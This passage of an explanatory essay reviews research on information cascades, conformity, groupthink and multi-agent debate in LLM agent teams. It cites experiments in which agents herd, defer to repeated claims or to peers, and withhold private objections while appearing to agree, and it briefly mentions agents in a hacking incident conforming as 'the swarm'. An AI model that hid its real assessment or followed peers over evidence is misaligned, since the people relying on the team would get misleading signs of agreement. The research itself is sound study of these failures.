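Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, the other with one *a* and two *b*. They picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew one ball from it, which indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. The participants then guessed the urn aloud, one after another, and earned money for a correct guess. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough that a rational person would have ignored a contrary draw. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds (73%).

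Most participants therefore behaved as the theory predicts, in a setting designed to match it. They knew how reliable a draw was and that everyone had exactly one. Agents on an office task don't know how reliable their teammates' information is or how much of it each teammate has.

### How models weigh other agents' choices

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports a version of the urn experiment with nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model acted as a doctor choosing between two diagnoses, a lawyer judging whether a case would end in acquittal or conviction, or an analyst classifying a start-up. It received one piece of private evidence and the choices of one to three advisers, some described as human and some as AI. The prompt stated how accurate each source was. The researchers estimated the weight the models gave to each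 source. Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1, and a higher weight means the models relied on the source too much.

| Case | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own evidence | Weight on an adviser | Followed own evidence when the sources balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models gave others' choices too much weight only where all the evidence was poor. This case is the most like a vague task, where an agent has little reason of its own to prefer A or B. The excess is modest. An adviser who is right 55% of the time should raise a probability from 50% to 55%, and a weight of 1.55 raises it to about 58%. Human and AI advisers received nearly the same weight.

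The paper attributes the legal result to uncertainty, but only the legal case used 55% signals, so something about legal questions might also explain it. The advisers' choices were also part of the prompt, so the experiment measured a single step of a cascade, not what happens when each model's choice becomes evidence for the next.

### 168,480 agents and 48 songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let whole chains of copying develop. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate "worlds". In some worlds, participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

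In the new version, each agent had a short persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw 48 titles of newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. Hashemi and colleagues ran 13 models, each in 17 worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts.
- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the titles in random order.
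- In eight worlds with strong influence, another 720 agents each saw the same counts, and the titles ran from most to least recommended.

To measure how far a group moved from independent judgment, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in a world with counts and *qᵢ* its share in the independent world. It is zero when the shares are identical and grows faster than the shift itself. If two songs split the vote 50:50 independently, a 60:40 result gives 0.02 and a 90:10 result gives 0.37.

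All 13 models diverged from their own independent judgment under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The measure isn't proportional to the shift in the models' shares, so these ratios don't mean that the shares moved nine or four times as far. Models that don't reason at length before answering had 2.4 times the divergence of those that do under weak influence, and 3.2 times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level.

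Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well a song's appeal in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world predicted its success. The table gives the correlations for people and three of the models, with 1 meaning perfect prediction.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
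| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the first 30 agents under strong influence almost completely determined what the next 690 recommended. With GPT-5, both correlations were high, probably because its early agents recommended the songs that later ones would have chosen alone.

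Human groups tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, the second half of the choices matched independent taste better than the first half. Among the models, the match improved in some cases and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. More capable models diverged less: under strong influence, divergence had a correlation of −0.85 with a general capability score. But Hashemi and colleagues note that greater capability did not ensure self-correction. All 13 models are weaker than the best now available, so current models may well herd less than these averages suggest.

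The comparison with people is loose, because people heard music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and recommended them. Comparing a model with its own independent world avoids this problem. The experiment also concerns taste, which makes it more relevant to goals than a test with right answers. The agents had more information than agents with a vague instruction do, since each read the full lyrics of four songs. But an agent could recommend only songs it had picked from the list, and the counts influenced those picks too. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell. The corresponding risk in a team is that once the plan mentions only reading A, nobody examines reading B.

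### Agreement when no option is right

Agents also converge when neither option is correct. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents two meaningless options, named "k" and "z". Half of each group started with "k" and half with "z". At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' current choices and had to state which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and news reports described it as 1,000 agents agreeing spontaneously.

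For nearly every model, one formula described the probability that an agent chose the first option:

*P* = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m*, the first option's lead, is its number of supporters minus the other option's, divided by the size of the group. *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. With *β* = 0, an agent chooses at random. With *β* = 3 and a group of 50 split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2 and the agent joins the larger side with a probability of about 0.77. Each agent that does so increases the lead, which makes the next one more likely to follow.

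A group of *N* agents quickly reaches full agreement if *β* is above roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models *β* falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. Teams of five or ten agents are far below all these limits.

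In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks. That ingredient is enough for shared confabulation. An agent that picks "k" because others did has no information about "k", and neither did the agents it copied.

Real readings differ from "k" and "z" in that models prefer some to others. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of political and social positions and nine models. They added a bias *h* to the formula, so an agent responds to *m* + *h* instead of *m*. On the pair about how to classify gender, groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always moved to the same position from an even start. When 90% started with the opposite position, practically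 every group ended there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the groups settled on renewables from any starting point.

Whether a group can get stuck in this way depends on both *β* and *h*. With *β* = 2, the formula implies that a group can get stuck if *h* is below about 0.27. At that value, an agent chooses its preferred option 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, so a group may stay stuck even when its agents have a clear preference. The condition for getting stuck held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, 60% with a Gemini model and 30% with a ChatGPT model.

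Such a group is harder to shift than a classic cascade. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported the position the group disfavoured, waited until the group had switched, and then removed them. The group kept its new position. Unlike agents in the economists' model, these agents respond to the size of the majority itself, however little evidence it contains. A weak contrary hint that would break a rational cascade may therefore not change this group's position.

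### Small groups and luck

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which no agent sees the whole group. Two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five encounters. For four models, they recorded the probability of saying each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to thousands of agents. They checked the simulations against runs with the models themselves.

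Groups often settled on a different word than a single agent's preference would suggest. Some groups strengthened a preference, some developed one where single agents had none, and some reversed it. For example, the four models individually had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two, which testing one agent alone would not have revealed.

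Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 0.599 with three agents, 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. In small groups, a few early encounters can determine which word the group settles on. A small team with a vague task may therefore agree firmly on one reading in one run and on a different reading in the next, which would show that the agreement was partly due to chance.

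The game rewards agreement for its own sake, and so does teamwork to some extent. If one agent merges duplicates while another deletes lapsed customers, the list may end up worse than if both had followed the same reading, whichever it was. An agent therefore has a good reason to adopt the reading in the plan even if it thinks the other is equally likely. This becomes a problem when someone later treats the agent's cooperation as evidence of what the manager meant.

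### Copying when nobody has evidence

None of these experiments gave agents a vague task, and the classic model rests on an assumption that such a task may not meet. Its choosers each have private evidence, and the harm of a cascade is that this evidence goes to waste. The size of the loss depends on how good the evidence was:

| Accuracy of each private signal | Right in the end by copying | Majority of 11 shared signals |
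|---|---|---|
| 50% (no evidence) | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

When agents have all read the same sentence and the same files, those that copy earlier agents throw away little or no information. Either the text gives no clue to what the manager wants, which puts the agents in the top row, or it gives them all the same clue.

The harm is that copying makes the choice look better supported than it was. Suppose the record shows 11 agents all endorsing reading A. A reader who assumes they judged independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, would put the odds on A at (0.7/0.3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1. The same record could arise if the agents had private signals of that quality but the third and later agents were copying, and the correct odds would then be about 3 to 1. It could also arise if they had no evidence, in which case the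 odds would still be even.

A rational chooser in the economists' model makes this correction because it knows who saw what before choosing. An agent given a plan and a favourable review may not know whether the reviewer considered reading B. The experiment with medical, legal and investment cases doesn't show whether models make the correction when they can, because its prompts gave each adviser's accuracy as it would be without other information.

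Teams do sometimes meet the classic assumption, because their members' contexts diverge as they work. One agent may open a folder and find the manager's complaint about customers who never buy anything, while the others see only the customer list. That agent has private evidence for reading B. If it defers to a plan that three teammates have already endorsed, the team loses its only real clue about which reading is correct.

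## Why an agent gives up its own reading

An agent that drops reading B because its teammates have endorsed reading A shows conformity, the psychological term for giving up one's own answer for the one that others state. Psychologists have studied conformity in people for decades, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

### Asch's lines

The best-known experiment is Solomon Asch's. Seven to nine students looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. Only one was a real participant. The others had instructions to agree on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, and that about a quarter of them never did. The Psychologist, a magazine of the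 British Psychological Society, stresses that the other 63.2% of answers defied the majority, a figure given in only one of 20 recent American textbooks.

In Asch's line-judging experiments, a single opponent had little effect, and participants erred 3.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities, of up to 15 people, added little. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority did.

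Participants who had given in explained themselves in different ways. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the rest of the group was right. Some didn't want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they felt they had to hide.

### Evidence or expectations

The first of those explanations is about the lines, and the other two are about the people in the room. Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence is conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together.

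According to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, a psychology textbook, informational influence normally changes what a person privately thinks, while normative influence may change only what the person says. The same distinction is useful for agents. An agent's private answer is the one it gives when no other agent will see it, and its public statement is what it tells the team. The agent has internalized the majority's answer if both change to match it, and is withholding its private answer if only the public statement changes.

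Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students, each of whom faced a wrong majority 24 times. Students who sat with the others made 7.08 errors on average, and students who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions made 5.92. In a third version, also behind partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The average rose to 12.47 errors because the reward had also made the students a team, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

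In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested six models for normative influence. Each model voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a choice with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a preference and reported that a few other voters favoured the other fruit. Four models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. A fifth, GPT-5.1, began to switch when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the voters would go on working together. Five of the six also showed informational influence, conforming more when the other voters had seen the room and its lighting.

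A choice between fruits resembles a choice between readings in that neither option is correct. But the model's preference came from one line in the prompt. An agent that has worked out a reading from the project files might hold on to it more firmly.

Some apparent social influence may not require other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small models a question, inserted a few lines of text, and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

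| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

B stands for whichever wrong answer was being tested. Repeating a nonexistent option had little effect (15.2%), so the models were not copying just any letter. Expert status added to the effect, but most of it came from the repeated statement itself. So a sentence in a plan could sway even an agent that doesn't know who wrote it.

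### Who the peers are said to be

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions, and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone, and the experiment used only the questions it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again in a fresh context, alongside answers from seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option.

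On average, the models adopted that option 13.3% of the time, compared with 32% for people in an earlier report by Asch. One small model conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other exceeded 16.9%. Three of the 12 models also took part in Hu and Qu's experiment, where conformity was far higher, so a model's conformity rate is not fixed. The two set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Hu and Qu keep the model's first answer in view and prompt it to answer again.

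Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. This makes sense if its correct answers on those tasks were partly luck, because it would then have little basis for keeping them when seven peers disagreed.

Soffer and colleagues then added one sentence that assigned the model to a group, and labelled each peer as belonging to the same group or another.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
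|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "Green", with no meaning | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The rise from the unlabelled 13.3% with the model's own family and the fall from it with humans could both be due to chance. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another.

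In Asch's experiments, people conformed much less when one peer gave the right answer, but the language models on average did not. When one of the seven peers answered correctly, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a change small enough to be chance. All four models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while five smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the right one had nearly as many supporters.

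When a wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. With the labels "AI" and "human", conformity was 20.0% when one human gave the right answer and six AI peers gave the wrong one, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs and wrong. A human manager who joins a team of agents' discussion as one participant among many might therefore have less influence than she expects, unless the agents treat her words as instructions.

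When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their conformity halved to 6.7% and most of the effects of group labels disappeared. A single ally still did not reliably help (6.0%). These models are much weaker than the best current ones, and every question had a right answer that the model had already found.

### Answers close to one's own

Newer models conform too, and how much depends on what the others propose. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences that were each missing a word, including one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled each blank 100 times, which showed the words it used and how often. In the rainforest sentence, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless".

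The researchers then offered the model its favourite word, one alternative, and two fillers, again 100 times. In some runs they also told the model that up to ten other participants had all chosen the same word, which was either the favourite or the alternative, whichever the model chose less often without being told about others' choices. The table shows how much that word's share rose when the model was told about ten participants.

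| The alternative to the model's favourite word | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

The other participants gave no reasons. A single participant produced a rise of 22 points in the first row, and increasing the number from five to ten changed little. With ten, the rise in that row ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

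This experiment is the closest of these to a vague task because several words fit each blank and no single one is correct. Suppose an agent working alone would choose reading A in 80 of 100 runs and reading B in 20. If readings behaved like the words in this experiment, the agent would choose B in about 69 of 100 runs when its team proposed B.

The last row suggests that peers can't talk a model into just anything, but this limit could do harm in the customer list example. If agents on this model nearly always take "clean up" to mean removing duplicates, the agent that found the complaint would also have chosen A had it not opened that folder. Its teammates are therefore trying to persuade it of a reading that comes easily to it, whereas if it argues for B, it is trying to persuade them of one they would rarely or never produce. The experiment measured single words, not goals, but if the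 pattern holds, the lone agent with evidence is easier to persuade than the team without it.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' answers may have changed it for another reason. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated changes caused by the other answers from the rest. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after a request to reconsider, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

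Five copies of the model each answered 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 cases. In 37% of these, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone; the rest were stable. Copies changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing the others' answers, but in 1,342 of those they had also changed when reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone and moved to a peer's answer when it saw one. That left 960 changes, or 29.3% of the stable cases. Counting every change as conformity would have overstated it by a factor of about two and a half.

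These rates come from questions on which the copies already disagreed, so they overstate how unstable the model is in general. They also depend on the model and the wording. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a test on another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

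Of the 960 conforming changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Conformity therefore did slightly more good than harm on questions of fact, possibly because agents that know the answer tend to agree with each other. Agents guessing what the manager wants without evidence don't have that advantage.

For a team with a vague task, the 37% matters as much as the 29.3%. If a lead agent asks a teammate to reconsider reading B and the teammate switches to A, it might have switched after any request to think again, even though the record will look as if the case for A persuaded it. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to ask some agents for their reading twice without showing them the plan in between.

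### Has the agent changed its mind?

Even when peers do cause an agent to change its answer, the change may affect only what the agent says. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to get from the church to Spain, although nobody writes "Spain". They then had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and checked whether "Spain" was still present in the model's internal activity when it gave in.

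A language model processes text in a series of layers. Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activity in a layer into the words the model is disposed to produce. They recorded how often the unspoken step ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the step appeared in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place, and a score near 1 means it was nearly always there.

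Another version of the experiment hid the model's own earlier answer from it. The scores below are for cases where the model gave in to three peers.

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

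Models that had joined the majority often still computed the first step towards their original answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening this step brought back the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated place. The same intervention had no effect in the other two models.

A high score shows that the model represents something, but not that it believes it. A low score is even weaker evidence about belief. When a coordinator told the agents to state a given answer whatever they thought, the score fell to 0.25 in one model and almost to 0 in the others, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't prove that it changed its mind. The method would also be hard to apply to a goal, because no known intermediate word would reveal whether an agent still favours reading B.

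In Ni and Zou's experiments, three of the four models gave in more often when they couldn't see their own earlier answer, and the difference was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in people. Students who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others made 1.67 errors, compared with 7.08 for those who didn't, even though nobody would collect the paper. An agent that joins a team late has no earlier answer. When Ni and Zou had models answer for the first time after their peers, the models gave in on 43% to 77% of questions.

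In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) studied how agents withhold their views on policy questions, which have no right answer. Twenty agents discussed a rule, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompt gave 16 of them a private objection to the rule, which they stated when asked in confidence. Their prompts also included statements that they wanted to fit in and that most others approved of the rule. In the group discussion, 64% to 94% of these objectors voiced no opposition, depending on the model. Without those two statements, the range was still 52% to 92%. When one participant then openly objected and asked whether anyone else felt the same, opposition rose substantially in 48% of discussions for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models.

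The scoring was crude because it relied on keywords and counted neutral remarks as conformity. The objections also came from the prompt rather than the agents' own work. Still, the result shows that a team can look unanimous while most of its members would object in private.

### Groupthink

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis named a similar failure in human groups "groupthink". He studied foreign-policy disasters such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and concluded that able advisers had stopped criticising one another. The management reference page *Groupthink* quotes the definition: members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

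*Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) lists the main conditions as high cohesion, isolation from contrary views, and the lack of an impartial leader. Janis also described eight symptoms. Groups overestimate themselves, feeling invulnerable and believing without question in their own morality. They close their minds by explaining away warnings and caricaturing opponents. They also press for uniformity, as members censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement, pressure dissenters, and shield the group from unwelcome information.

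Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Historical case studies have supported it more than laboratory experiments have, according to 1998 reviews by James Esser and by Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis. Cohesion, the cause Janis emphasised most, did not reliably produce groupthink in the laboratory. Leaders who pushed their own solution had a more consistent effect. Under a later account, the ubiquity model, groupthink doesn't need Janis's conditions and can arise in ordinary groups.

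Some of Janis's causes have close counterparts in agent teams:

| Cause in human groups | Counterpart in agent teams |
|---|---|
| Isolation from outside views | Close. Agents may read only the project files and each other's messages. |
| A leader who states a preference early | Close. The lead often writes the plan before any teammate starts. |
| Members with similar backgrounds | Close, and stronger than in people if all agents run on one model. |
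| Cohesion | Partial. Group labels raise conformity, but this does not show attachment to the group. |
| Fear of exclusion | None known, though a prompt can have a similar effect. |

Soffer and colleagues point out that a model has no reputation to protect and faces no consequences for standing alone. They suspect that it learned to conform from the many texts about people who have these concerns. Consistent with this, a sentence about a performance review changed the votes of the agents in Bito and colleagues' study, although no review would follow. Agents may also develop something like cohesion without being given a label. Soffer and colleagues mention agents in a 2026 hacking incident that called themselves "the swarm" and showed strong pressure to conform to the group's norms.

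In *GILCID* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues try to measure groupthink in agent teams directly. They define five measures, which cover groupthink and three related effects: groups moving to more extreme positions, minorities falling silent, and pressure to conform. They report human-like groupthink that shifts both the groups' decisions and the positions agents express, and they examine the influence of the task, group size and authority. If the ubiquity model is right, cohesion isn't needed to explain this behaviour. A shared language model and a plan that arrives first may be enough to produce it in agents.

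### When there is nothing to check against

None of these experiments measured how often an agent gives up its own reading of a vague task because its teammates have chosen another. Applying their results to such tasks is an inference, but several of the results agree.

Models conformed more on harder tasks and towards answers they might have given on their own. In the experiment with medical, legal and investment cases, they gave other people's choices too much weight only where all the evidence was poor. A vague instruction combines these conditions because it is hard to interpret, has several plausible readings and offers little evidence for choosing between them. An agent can check a sum by doing it again, which is probably why reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Rereading "clean up the customer list" gives the agent no new information, so reasoning should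 protect less against conformity there.

In principle, the same uncertainty should make an agent trust its teammates less. Deutsch and Gerard expected people to discount others' judgments if they saw that the others were just as unsure, though they had no data on this. But small models yielded to a repeated statement that had no source, so some agents probably won't check what their teammates' agreement is based on.

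The agent that found the complaint is in a better position because it can point to a document, but it has to hold out every time it looks at the plan. Suppose it gives in only 13.3% of the time, as the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment did on questions they had already solved. If each look were an independent test, the chance that it still held reading B after five looks would be 0.867⁵, or about 49%. The true figure is probably higher, since an agent that resists once may well resist again, as Asch's participants did.

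## Whether discussion corrects a wrong reading or settles it

An agent that thinks its team has chosen the wrong reading can argue against it instead of giving in or keeping quiet. If good arguments persuade the team more often than bad ones, a team that talks things over should catch its bad guesses.

### How a debate runs

Researchers usually study discussion between agents in a form called multi-agent debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the procedure:

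1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, together with its own earlier answer.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

The prompt tells agents to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice". No agent has to defend a side, so despite its name, the procedure is closer to a committee revising its drafts.

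A vote over five answers usually beats a single answer, even if the agents never communicate. Measuring what discussion adds therefore requires comparing the vote after the debate with a vote on the first answers.

### Why the vote may do all the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using teams of five agents on the same model. The questions came from seven benchmarks on topics including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read every other agent's answers.

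| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did slightly better than the vote on a few benchmarks, such as medicine with Qwen, but on average it lost some of the vote's gains.

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as something like an urn of marbles. Suppose an agent has six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a marble for each. If all five agents started with the same mix of marbles, three of the five answers will be right on average. The agent then has nine marbles for the right answer and six for the wrong one, so its probability of giving the right answer is still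 0.6.

More generally, let *n* be the number of marbles, *p* the share for the right answer and *k* the number of answers the agent reads. The expected share after the round is

(*np* + *kp*)/(*n* + *k*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Gains and losses cancel out over many debates, but the share can still move in any single debate. If all five answers are right, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. The next round starts from the new share. Each round adds a smaller fraction of the marbles than the last, so luck in the first rounds has the most influence on where the debate ends up.

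A vote, by contrast, amplifies even a small advantage for the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the team grows. But if the manager wants lapsed customers removed (reading B) and each agent has a 90% chance of choosing duplicates (reading A), the majority of five will choose A 99% of the time.

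The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that an agent counts answers without weighing them, so a right answer with a good argument adds one marble, the same as a wrong answer with a bad one. The second is that the agents it reads, itself included, have the same average belief as it does. This is true of identical agents that all read each other, but it can fail if agents form a chain or a ring, or run on different models.

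The measurements mostly fit. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents went from 79.0% to 78.7% on a test of completing everyday descriptions and from 82.3% to 83.4% on common sense. But in formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks like harm. In arithmetic it started at 54% and stayed flat, but the same model working alone scored 81%, so the first exchange may already have done damage. Choi and colleagues also had agents debate summaries of news articles, which have no single right answer, and the quality of the best summary hardly changed.

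### What lets discussion beat a vote

In this model, debate helps only if something biases the agents towards the truth. Choi and colleagues did this by making any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so they also tried making agents keep any answer that matched the majority's. Accuracy rose to 75%, close to that of the simple vote. On a vague task, the majority's answer may only reflect a shared habit, and the second method would then prevent discussion from changing it.

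Later work has looked for more natural ways to bias debate towards correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate improves beliefs on average if agents weigh each other's answers by stated confidence and that confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents so that their private criticism of what they read tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result of Choi and colleagues with another 2025 proof that debate beats voting under different conditions.

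According to *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), discussion corrects a wrong majority only if at least one agent proposes the right answer and the evidence for it outweighs the greater number of agents behind the wrong one. For example, a team might answer 100 questions, with the majority right at first on 60, a minority right on 20, and nobody right on the other 20. If discussion leads the team to adopt 10 of the minority's right answers and find one that nobody had, but also to abandon three that the majority had right, the team gets eight more questions right than it would by voting without discussion.

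Debate does help some models. Zhao and colleagues found no benefit with Qwen2.5-3B, but with the newer Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% over eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers. The neutral result therefore applies to agents that only count answers, and some agents do more than that.

On a vague task, the agents may all miss the intended reading. When Richter and Papadakis had a model write ten programs from a vague description, all ten often shared one unintended reading. If cooperating agents do the same, none of them starts with the intended reading, and they would have to come up with it during the discussion.

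### More agreement without more accuracy

Discussion can also make a team agree more without making it more accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics and science questions to teams of ten identical agents without roles or other guidance. Agents revised their answers twice, after reading the other nine agents' answers in one condition and alone in another. Both conditions ended in a vote. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave their team's most common answer.

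| Questions | Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| Science and logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Science and logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
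| Science and logic | Ministral 3 8B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

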